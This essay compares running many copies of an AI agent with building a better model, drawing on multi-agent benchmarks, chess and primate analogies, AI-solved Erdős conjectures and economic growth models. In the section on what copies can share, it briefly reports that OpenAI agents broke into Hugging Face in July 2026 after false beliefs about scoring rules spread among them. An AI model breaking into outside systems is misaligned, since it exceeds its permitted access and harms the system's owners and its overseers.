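A company that wants to spend more on a problem can also let one copy work for longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures how much this helps for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare the solutions an agent produces with different budgets.

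Independent attempts provide a baseline for judging longer runs. If someone can always pick out the best attempt, making ten times as many attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points. The best of all the attempts is ten times as likely to be in the larger set as in the smaller one, and 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. In the experiments, longer runs kept improving the solutions, but past a certain length, each tenfold increase in tokens gained no more than independent attempts would have, even though the agent could build on what it had learned. The paper uses that length to decide when to stop extending a run and start parallel ones instead.

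According to Xie and Lian, long runs lose their advantage because the record of earlier steps fills up with abandoned ideas, making it harder for the model to pick out what matters, a problem known as context rot. A fresh copy starts with a clean record but has to rediscover anything useful that the earlier one found. The Elo result does not settle how valuable the extra attempts are, because an Elo rating measures how often one solution beats another, not by how much. Solutions produced with a tenfold budget could win ten times out of eleven while being only slightly better.

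### A thousand agents on one program

If a program is too large for one copy to write in the time available, repeated attempts won't produce it, so copies have to build different parts. In *Agensh* (September 2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried this with up to 1,024 copies. Many systems have a lead agent that hands out the work and collects the results, so the group can grow only as far as the lead agent can keep up. Their system has no lead agent. Every worker gets the same instructions apart from its number, and repeatedly reads the goal and the other workers' progress, claims a piece of work, does it, checks it, and merges it into the shared code.

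The workers keep their code on a platform that records every change and flags conflicting edits, and they can message each other through a chat program. They also share a board of very short notes, which they use to claim tasks, record confirmed facts and report ideas that failed. According to the instructions, failures are the most valuable entries because they stop other workers from trying the same thing.

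The jobs came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents receive a finished program that they can run but not read. They have to write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access, and hidden tests measure how close they get. The team chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks: FFmpeg, which processes audio and video; GROMACS, which simulates molecules; pandoc, which converts documents; the programming language PHP; and ctags, which indexes source code. The original programs range from about 100,000 lines of code for pandoc to 2.8 million for PHP. Every run used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lasted six hours. The results, as the percentage of hidden tests passed, were:

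| Agents | Average of five tasks | pandoc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024. The five-task average rose less evenly. Each doubling added 0.5 points between 1 and 8 agents, 2.9 points between 8 and 32, and 1.1 points between 32 and 128. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

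These gains came with a large increase in total computing power, which the experiment did not hold fixed. The team started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that. By this schedule, the 128-agent run came to about 700 agent-hours and the 1,024-agent run to about 4,800, compared with six for the single agent. The largest group therefore had about 800 times as much agent time, and it raised the pandoc score from 34 to 55 percent. The paper gives no token totals, so the ratio of computing power could be somewhat different.

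A fairer comparison would be a single agent that worked for 700 hours, or about a month. It is hard to guess how it would do, because single agents seldom keep going for even six hours. The team had to use an automatic prompt to remind the agent that there was always new work to find.

The case for a large group is much stronger when speed matters more than cost. The 128-agent group had passed 30 percent of the pandoc tests after half an hour. The 32-agent group was above that mark after an hour and the 8-agent group after an hour and a half, while the single agent needed more than two hours. Only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the half-hour mark, and they had run for about 15 agent-hours in total. The largest group therefore reached 30 percent at least four times sooner than the single agent, using less than eight times the agent time. The last few percentage points took far more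 agent time than the first thirty.

The workers also developed ways of cooperating that their instructions did not specify. In the eight-agent run on GROMACS, workers agreed on a common interface and built separate modules for it. With 32 agents on PHP, several workers approved a contribution, then withdrew their approval when another worker found a case where it failed. With 128, workers chose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, some specialised in merging other workers' code, and a worker with code to merge would contact several of these specialists and give it to the first who sent a valid reply. These examples come from the logs of successful cooperation, and they don't show how much of their time the agents spent reviewing and merging.

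### The same budget for teams and single agents

Whether more agents help often depends on whether they add to the total computing budget or share a fixed one. In Agensh, each new agent comes with its own budget, so a larger group has more in total. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so larger teams had less computing power per member. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks.

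Teams did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions. Agents that communicated directly with each other scored 9.2 percent higher on web browsing. Every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent, on a planning game in which each step limits the next. Agents that split a plan must summarise their information for each other, which uses up tokens and leaves things out. Team performance also suffered on tasks that required many different tools, because each agent had too little of the budget left to use them well.

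When agents worked separately and someone combined their results at the end, errors multiplied 17.2-fold. A central agent that checked the work before passing it on reduced this to 4.4-fold. Agensh has no central agent, but its workers test their own work and Git stops them from merging conflicting edits, which may be why it avoided the worst of this problem.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The Agensh results are consistent with this threshold, since the single agent passed only 34 percent of the pandoc tests and 19 percent on average. Human-level AI in the professional sense would do most professional tasks well, so it would be above 45 percent on nearly all of them. If the threshold held, teams of copies on a fixed budget would be useful mainly for jobs that one professional could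 not finish alone. That seems plausible, and is roughly how people use teams. But the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The model is better at picking the right form of organisation, which it did for 87 percent of held-out cases.

Teams also seem poorly suited to multi-hop questions, which require answering one question before asking the next. The website Tandemly describes an experiment in which Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer such questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue. At all but very small budgets, the single agent matched or beat every team, across three families of models. Some of the success of earlier multi-agent systems probably came from extra tokens that nobody had counted.

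Agents working in parallel can do better if they share findings as they work. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), several agents work on the same question while a separate model keeps notes on what each has found, tried and ruled out. An agent that sees something useful in the notes can ask for details, and the note-keeping model answers from the full record. The researchers tested this on two web-search benchmarks and a set of difficult expert questions. A single agent using DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 56.0. A team of two averaged 57.3 when it pooled its findings only at the end, and 65.0 when it had shared notes.

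Both teams had about twice the single agent's budget, so the doubling alone added 1.3 points and the notes added another 7.7. To use the notes, the researchers had to train a model to keep them and then run it alongside the agents. In tests with up to eight agents, larger teams spent less of their effort searching and more consulting each other's notes, which limits how much each new member can add.

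### Scaling up or scaling out

A budget can go into one stronger agent (scaling up) or into more agents (scaling out). *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when scaling out is better for a simple task in which agents choose between two possible answers by majority vote.

They measure how far an agent is above chance. An agent that is right 51 percent of the time has an edge of 0.02, one that is right 60 percent of the time has an edge of 0.2, and one that is always right has an edge of 1. Giving an agent x times as much computing power multiplies its edge by x^β. Arranging N agents in a hierarchy of votes multiplies the edge by N^s. If N agents share a fixed budget B, each gets B ÷ N, so the group's edge is proportional to:

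(B ÷ N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s − β)

Adding agents helps if s is greater than β and hurts if s is smaller. These power laws hold only while the edge is small, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

Suppose s is 0.4, β is 0.2, and an agent starts at 51 percent accuracy. Spending a hundred times the budget on that single agent would raise its accuracy to 52.5 percent, while spending it on an organisation of a hundred agents would give 56.3 percent. If β were 0.5, the single agent would reach 60 percent and outperform the organisation.

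The organisation starts at a disadvantage. Even if agents make independent errors and understand each other perfectly, a majority vote's edge over chance grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of votes, so s can't be much above 0.5. Shared errors and misunderstandings lower it. In a hierarchy where each manager takes the majority of three independent reports, voting multiplies a small edge by 1.5 at each level. If managers misread more than one report in six, the misreadings reduce the edge by more than voting increases it, and the top of a tall hierarchy does no better than a coin toss.

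Tall hierarchies are hard to avoid with many copies, because each manager can read only a limited amount at once. The Agensh agents could take in about 272,000 tokens at a time. A manager with that limit could read about 270 reports of 1,000 tokens each, so a million workers would need three levels of managers.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations, although they argue that the same limits explain Kim and colleagues' results. The comparison between s and β should apply more widely than to yes-or-no votes, but nobody yet knows what the two exponents would be for a research project. These exponents also change as models improve. Any advance that helps a single agent make better use of a large budget raises β, which raises the standard an organisation has to meet.

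### Estimates from Ord and Brown

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish an AI's competence (how well it does tasks itself) from its coordination (how well it works with others as the group grows). They judge that current systems often exceed human experts in competence but are poor at coordination. Part of their evidence is a September 2026 post by the philosopher Toby Ord, which they cite for the claim that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

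They use the same post's estimate that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. This power, called the parallel exponent (λ), converts the number of workers into their effective effort. At these values, doubling the number of agents increases output by 39 to 60 percent. A thousand copies on one job would do the work of 28 to 110, and a million would do the work of about 760 to 12,000. The estimate for a million extrapolates far beyond the size of any group in these experiments. Still, counting copies can be misleading, because with a million copies on a single project, whether the exponent is 0.48 or 0.68 makes more difference than a tenfold change in the number of chips.

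Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Speed is probably the main reason to use a group. A company might pay several times as much to have a result tomorrow instead of waiting a month for a single agent. The early stage of the pandoc run shows that groups can achieve this kind of speedup, at least for software that divides into many features.

According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2026 that multi-agent coordination accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but someone in his position sees many results that outsiders do not.

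Training may explain some of the weakness. OpenAI researchers report that when they train agents to work as a group, the agents easily settle into working independently. Xie and Lian describe a similar result for Parallel-R1, a system in which a single model can split its reasoning into parallel threads. The model went back to reasoning in sequence once researchers stopped rewarding it for using threads. Occasional rewards increased its use of threads from 13.6 to 63 percent but made little difference to its accuracy. Developers have had much more practice training models to work alone, so low exponents may reflect past training and could rise if developers find a better way to reward cooperation.

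### What copies can share that people cannot

Copies of one model should coordinate better than human workers. They have identical weights, so they interpret a message in the same way, and one copy can pass another its complete working state, including the whole codebase and every step of its reasoning so far. People have to explain what they know, and much of it is hard to put into words. Imas and colleagues add that copies can pursue a common objective, whereas employees also have their own careers to think about.

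Passing on a working state is most useful at the start of a job. A copy could spend a week learning how a large program works, and its developer could then duplicate it a thousand times. Each duplicate would start with everything the original had learned, whereas no human organisation can copy an expert's knowledge this way. Each duplicate would still need computer memory to store its own record of the context.

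Merging the copies again is much harder. A copy's record of its context depends on the order of the words. Xie and Lian explain that if two copies continue from the same point, their records assign the same positions to different words, and neither copy has taken account of what the other wrote. Some researchers have modified their software to join the records anyway, but this makes the system fragile and requires extra training. Others put the copies' output into one long text and have the model read it again. That works, but a thousand copies that had each written 100,000 tokens would produce 100 million tokens, hundreds of times more than an Agensh agent can take in. The output then has to be summarised, so the copies face much the same problem as people who rely on summaries of each other's work.

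Copies with identical weights understand each other's messages more easily, but they are also less likely to notice when a message is wrong. False beliefs can spread through a group this way. Imas and colleagues say this happened with false beliefs about scoring rules among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The experiments so far hardly test the advantages of copies. The Agensh workers all used the same model, but they started with only their instructions and sent each other notes of up to 100 characters, or 300 when they had finished a change. Other workers could open a longer version. Human programmers usually tell each other more than this. AgentFugue comes closer because its note-keeping model can go back to an agent's full record. It also shows the clearest gain from communication, but an agent still receives a summary rather than another agent's working state.

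The low exponents are therefore good evidence about teams of agents that communicate as people do, but weaker evidence about what copies could achieve. Imas and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure how output changes with the number of identical copies, with each copy's computing power held fixed. Agensh already does roughly this for software. A further experiment could test the advantage unique to copies by letting one agent study pandoc for an hour, duplicating it 128 times, and comparing the copies with 128 agents that each start from scratch.

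## What greater quality adds

Even if a million copies could pool everything they knew, they would still have only one model's ideas. More copies won't help with a problem that needs a concept the model never forms, though a better mind might. People who expect great things from superintelligence tend to think many important problems are like this. Sceptics think few are, or that no mind could do much better on them than people already do.

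### Humans and chimpanzees

The standard example of a gain from quality is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the argument that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years. On this argument, having more chimpanzees or faster ones would make no difference.

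Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but Yudkowsky doubts that size explains most of the gap in ability. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, yet the path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took about five million years, so better algorithms (ways of processing information) probably explain most of the gap. He infers from the fourfold difference in brain size that large gains in ability don't always need exponentially more hardware.

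Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had been of little use to early humans, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work for less food. The brain grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy for most of the time it was growing. He admits this gives no figure for the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and among living people brain size correlates only weakly with measured IQ.

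The opposing explanation is that people became powerful through culture, by accumulating knowledge. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that human ancestors' brains had finished quadrupling in size before language, cooking or farming appeared. On this view, one person cut off from society could not have worked out general relativity. Bostrom points to isolated hunter-gatherer bands, whose skills far exceed those of apes without the help of a large society, but he concedes that even a small band inherits language and techniques from many earlier generations.

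If culture explains most of the gap, a better mind may not be able to repeat the gain, because learning to accumulate knowledge happens only once. Yudkowsky replies that humanity may be only 1 percent of the way past this threshold, since people can talk but can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head or duplicate Einstein a thousand times. This is reasonable, but it supports the case for many well-connected copies at least as much as the case for quality. He also acknowledges the counterargument that the step from no accumulation to a little may be worth more than everything that follows.

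Culture can't be the whole explanation, because even intensively trained chimpanzees absorb very little of it. Better brains were necessary for the gains that culture and numbers then multiplied. The comparison can't show whether there is another threshold above the human level. Yudkowsky thinks a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every such threshold. He grants that human powers of abstraction seem sufficient to understand every future technology people can imagine, but people could hardly imagine a technology that was beyond those powers.

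### Pruning the search

A better mind can save work by ignoring bad options. Suppose that solving a problem takes ten steps, with 30 plausible options at each step, and that only one sequence works. There are 30¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 590 trillion. If a million copies each tried a million different sequences, they would cover about 0.17 percent of the total. A mind that could correctly dismiss 27 of the 30 options at every step would have only 3¹⁰ sequences left, or 59,049, and could try them all by itself.

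This example assumes that nobody can tell whether a step was right until the end. If each step could be tested separately, even the weaker mind would need at most 300 tests, and 30 copies could finish in ten rounds. How much greater quality helps therefore depends heavily on feedback. A programmer whose tests fail at the first wrong line needs less insight than a theorist who may spend years on an idea before learning that it doesn't work.

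Chess shows the effects of both better judgment and more search. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, could compete with IBM's Deep Blue although the computer examined many millions of times as many positions. His judgment compensated for his much smaller search, but Deep Blue eventually beat him. Later programs combined judgment with search, and Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3, running on an ordinary processor, played far better than Kasparov.

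In 1999 Kasparov also played a crowd of more than 50,000 people in "Kasparov versus The World". About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after four months. According to Yudkowsky, the crowd played far better than its best individual members but could not match one better player. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably. The crowd was also mostly amateurs, unlike a million copies of a chess master.

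Yudkowsky believes that science, too, gains more from an extra decade than from extra people. One explanation is that discoveries have to come in order, as nobody could have invented the transistor before anyone discovered electricity. If so, copies would face the same limit as people, while a better mind might reach the next discovery in fewer steps. He prefers another explanation, that human institutions waste talent through bad funding decisions and reluctance to abandon old theories. Copies might avoid much of that waste even if they were no smarter than the people they replaced.

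Choosing a good question is a kind of pruning too, and often the most valuable kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. A million copies could each propose a question, but someone would still have to recognise the good ones. Questions can't be tested quickly the way proofs can, because it may take years of work to find out what they lead to.

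### Could speed and memory be enough?

Yudkowsky argues that quality is more than speed and memory, even though a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation. Some people will never understand linear algebra, he says, although in principle they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The simulated mind would understand linear algebra, but the person writing out the simulation still would not. An immortal mouse trained to follow the rules could run the same simulation.

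Someone who only wants the answer may not care whether the person or the paper understands it, but they would have to wait too long to get it. Karnofsky estimates 10¹⁴ operations per second for a human-level mind. At that rate, simulating one year of von Neumann's thinking is possible in principle, but it would take all eight billion people alive about 12,500 years, even if they shared the work perfectly, never slept and each did one operation per second. That is more than twice as long as writing has existed.

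A more realistic version of the argument involves an ordinary mind with better tools instead of a simulation. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, there is little left to gain. Chollet expects machines to be faster and have perfect recall, but says people can already get most of those benefits from tools such as computers.

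Tools don't remove every limit, though. A researcher can store a million measurements on a computer but can't consider them all at once, and a colleague can pass on only what fits into words. Smith suggests that some regularities in nature may be too diffuse for anyone to grasp or explain, and calls them "cloud laws". Language may be an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind how people communicate, with little success, but language models learned to write fluently anyway. Turbulence or the economy might be similar.

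Smith attributes this ability to a computer's capacity for handling data, not to greater intelligence. But if no group of people could do the work, however large or patient, the ability meets the practical definition of quality superintelligence, whatever its source. The comparison with copies depends on whether the work can be divided. If a pattern is visible only to a mind that takes in all the data together, a million copies that each study one part will miss it.

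### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that improvements in intelligence will become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips from 1971 to 2014, but it needed far more labour and money to do so because its research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

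These figures are stronger evidence against gains from more researchers than against gains from better ones. They show what happened when fields added people and money while researchers' brains stayed much the same. A million more chemists of the same ability might find the remaining drugs as hard to discover as the trend suggests. What a much better chemist would find is harder to predict, because that has never been tested. Thorstad replies that depletion doesn't depend on who works on the problems. That must be true eventually, but how depleted a field looks depends partly on the ability of the people searching it.

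Thorstad's argument also allows for moderate gains. He accepts that falling productivity may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but says its effect becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. A system somewhat better than the best human scientists could therefore be very valuable even if he is right that no intelligence explosion will follow.

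Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks, because many outcomes contain an "irreducible error" that no amount of thinking can remove. They predict that AI won't be able to forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them. For example, if the best possible forecaster would be right 75 percent of the time and good teams are already right 73 percent of the time, greater intelligence could improve on those teams by at most two percentage points.

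This limit applies to both routes. A million copies of a human-level AI can't predict a coin toss any better than one superintelligence can. Where the limit applies, the only argument for human-level AI is that there is no reason to build anything more intelligent.

It is much less clear how many tasks are close to the limit. Yudkowsky doubts that human thinking in general is close to it, and notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Clifford Sosin, another writer quoted by Smith, argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. That is a fair point about pure thought, but a better reasoner can also choose more informative experiments. If two laboratories each run ten experiments a year, and one needs three to settle a question while the other needs thirty, the first settles questions ten times as fast with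 the same equipment.

Smith expects large gains even if intelligence has nearly reached its limit. One of his examples is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines depend on many small tricks that no single employee knows in full. AI that recorded what every worker did could learn these tricks and suggest improvements in other factories. This would take patience and a lot of data, but no more intelligence than a good process engineer has.

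### Just above the human level

Much of the debate concerns minds that would surpass humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees or mice. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, the software engineer Steve Newman considers AI that is only modestly better than people at nearly all economically important tasks. He argues that small differences in ability can compound into large differences in output.

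Newman's explanation is that people break a complex job into parts, and those parts into smaller parts. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. With an advantage of *a* at each of *k* levels, the total advantage is:

a^k

A worker who is 12 percent better at each of ten levels is about three times as productive overall, and one who is twice as good at each level is about a thousand times as productive. Newman doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. He expects the lower figure if progress comes from a steady series of routine experiments. The higher figure would be possible only if human researchers routinely overlook breakthroughs that they could have found in their existing data.

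He illustrates the value of a good plan with a well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. One can find how far the fly travels by adding up its trips as an infinite series, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Ten people who all chose the series could check each other's sums, but they wouldn't save much work unless one of them saw the shortcut.

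At Ord's parallel exponents of 0.48 to 0.68, matching one worker who is four times as productive as one copy on a single job would take 8 to 18 copies. Matching a worker who is a thousand times as productive would take between about 26,000 and 1.8 million. In theory, a large data centre could just about run that many copies for one project, but not for many at once. The calculation also fails if the job contains a step that no copy can do.

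Newman's compounding has limits. The advantages at each level may not be independent, since a brilliant plan often leaves easier steps on which ability matters less. Better workers also have to wait for machines and training runs, just as faster copies do. Newman expects the largest effects on work that is complex, difficult and new, which makes sense because routine work has usually been simplified already. He also notes that crossing an ability threshold can matter more than any multiplier, since a slight improvement can let a system succeed at a task that was just beyond its reach.

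### Better models and more attempts

Mathematics offers one of the clearest ways to compare a better model with more attempts, because a computer can check the results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest, and required that a human's solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help.

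OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's failed attempts used up to $572, above the $300 budget, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the researchers calculated its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. To correct for this, they excluded a third Astra solution that had cost $405. If anything, an equal dollar budget favoured Sol, which could write roughly twice as many tokens for the same money.

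They then ran Astra again, less systematically, with larger budgets and different setups. Including the original attempts, the results were:

| Conjecture | Question, roughly | Solved | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How small can a set of whole numbers be kept if no two subsets have the same sum? | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
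| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the most links a network can have without a given pattern grow at any rational power from 1 up to 2? | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | | 0 of 172 | |

Conjectures 74 and 126 give the clearest evidence that a better model matters. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, never spending more than $271. The other four models tried each conjecture once with a $300 budget and failed all eight times. Luck is a poor explanation for this. Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions to conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four solutions to conjecture 126, so Astra wasn't just repeating one lucky argument.

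But the older models might still have succeeded with enough attempts. If Sol had a 3 percent chance of solving conjecture 74, a single failure would be unsurprising, and a hundred attempts would give it a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once. Running those attempts would cost at most about $30,000. Until someone does, the results show that Astra was far better per attempt, but not that it could do something that many copies of Sol couldn't.

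The further attempts raised Astra's total from two solved conjectures to five. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together, including that run, cost over $220,000. Every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered as much as extra ones. The researchers also changed the setup between attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of attempts, their length and the setup.

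The 172 failures on the other 56 conjectures suggest that Astra's average chance of success on them was below about 1.7 percent per attempt. If it were 1 percent for each conjecture, a hundred attempts at each would solve about 35 of them, for around $6 million at the average cost so far. But if Astra lacks an idea it needs for most of them, the same attempts would solve almost none. Most of the conjectures received about three attempts, which is too few to show which is true.

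None of this makes Astra's solutions superhuman in quality. The argument for conjecture 74 is elementary, and Bloom restated the disproof of conjecture 1 in terms he found more natural. Yet conjecture 1 dates from 1931, and mathematicians had published partial results on it without finding the answer. Erdős had guessed wrong in both cases, so people may have spent their time trying to prove false statements. A machine that has the capacity to look for both a proof and a disproof has an advantage that doesn't depend on deeper insight.

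The benchmark also rewards the ability to sustain long work, because a model has to write out its argument in complete formal detail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. One of the older models could in principle have found the right idea for a conjecture but reached its spending limit while formalising it.

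### OpenAI's mathematical results

Evidence from AI companies' own research is more impressive but harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that each resolved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. All had Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that none had been peer reviewed and that mathematicians still had to judge whether the results mattered. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many there were or what they cost. The number of failures matters because ten successes in twenty attempts would suggest much greater ability than ten in ten thousand.

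At least one of the ten results did not need the new model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that the older models Sol and Fable have since proved the existence of non-sofic groups (a kind of algebraic structure) in their ordinary chat interfaces. He concludes that often the only barrier is that nobody has asked a model the right question. But knowing that a solution is within reach is a substantial hint. Without it, a user would have little reason to choose this problem over hundreds of others that the older models can't solve.

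Other evidence points to persistence. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. In its second round, at least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Scientific American reports that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques in new places. In one case, a model completed an approach that the mathematicians who posed the problem had considered and found too tedious. Competent people with more time could have done this work, so a large number of human-level copies could also produce results like it.

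OpenAI published a much larger collection in October 2026. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in this release. Astra had accounted for five of the 17, so up to twelve more were solved in about two months.

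Some manuscripts in the collection are therefore easier to verify than others. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, people mainly have to check the formal statement, as with the Riemann proof. This check is easier for the Erdős conjectures, because the benchmark already has carefully chosen formal statements. A manuscript without a Lean proof needs expert readers, who are scarce. First Proof used thirty referees for 39 submissions, and at that rate the October collection would need more than 550 referees.

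The large number of manuscripts looks like an effect of volume, but the solved Erdős conjectures are harder to explain that way. Bloom had chosen them for their difficulty, and Astra had solved only five. The cause could be a better model, or OpenAI could have spent far more on each problem than Epoch did. Giving Astra the same problems, with as many attempts and as large a budget as OpenAI used, would help to separate the two explanations. If Astra then solved most of them, the October results would be due more to computing power than to a better model.

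## Firms and economic growth with human-level AI workers

A better model can solve mathematical problems that have defeated everyone, but most of the economy consists of work that people already know how to do. For that work, the number of workers may matter more than the brilliance of any of them. Economists often describe production with a formula in which output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and software) and labour L:

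Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

With α = 0.35, a common choice, doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by 27 percent. A second doubling costs twice as much and adds another 27 percent. The cost of repairs and replacements also doubles each time, so it eventually uses up everything the country invests, and growth stops unless technology improves or the population grows. But if a company can buy a computer that does a professional's job, investment can add labour as well as capital. Each doubling of both inputs then doubles output.

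Making some workers much more capable has a smaller effect in this formula. If 1 percent of workers became ten times as productive, the effective workforce would grow by 9 percent, and output would see a one-time rise of about 6 percent. The calculation leaves out anything these workers might invent, but it shows why the results of growth models depend so heavily on whether workers can be copied.

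### Three models of growth with AI workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson adds machines that can replace people to a formula of this kind. Each machine does the same work as a person, no better, and firms can make as many as they want, so only the price of the machines changes. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, other technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the population grows by 1.5 percent a year. While machines cost too much to replace people, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once they are cheap enough, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

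Most of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. In Hanson's formula, output grows at this rate once machines can do all the work:

(technology growth + 0.27 × rate of computer price decline) ÷ 0.23

If the price halves every two years, its rate of decline is about 35 percent, which gives the 45 percent growth. If the price halved every eight years, growth would be about 15 percent. If it stopped falling, growth would be 4.3 percent, even with unlimited machine workers. In this model, being able to copy workers is therefore not enough for very fast growth unless the copies also keep getting cheaper.

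Hanson calls his parameter values conservative. He assumes that machines never wear out and are ready as soon as someone pays for them, which overstates growth, but he also leaves out the savings that come from experience. In a version that includes them, steady growth becomes impossible once machines have taken over about 4 percent of labour's role, and output accelerates without limit. If customers insist on human service for a fifth of labour's original role, the economy in the main model doubles every 27 months instead of 18. His timing was wrong, since he cited a projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, and nothing close to that has happened.

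Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a line that rises over time. The two economists define AGI as the point where machines can perform all the tasks that humans can. Even then, one unit of capital does exactly as much of a task as one unit of labour. Output after full automation is:

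Y = A × (K + L)

Here A is the output of each unit. Output now depends on the sum of capital and labour, so the economy can keep growing by adding capital even if the population stays the same. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grows by about 2 percent a year when machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18 percent a year after full automation.

The 18 percent depends as much on saving as on AI. In the model, machines build more machines, and the growth rate is the share of output that people reinvest times A, the annual return on capital before wear, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and wear at 10 percent, and with their other settings households save 56 percent of output. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent. If households saved 30 percent, growth would be only 5 percent. Saving more than half of output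 is unusual today, but so is a 50 percent return on capital.

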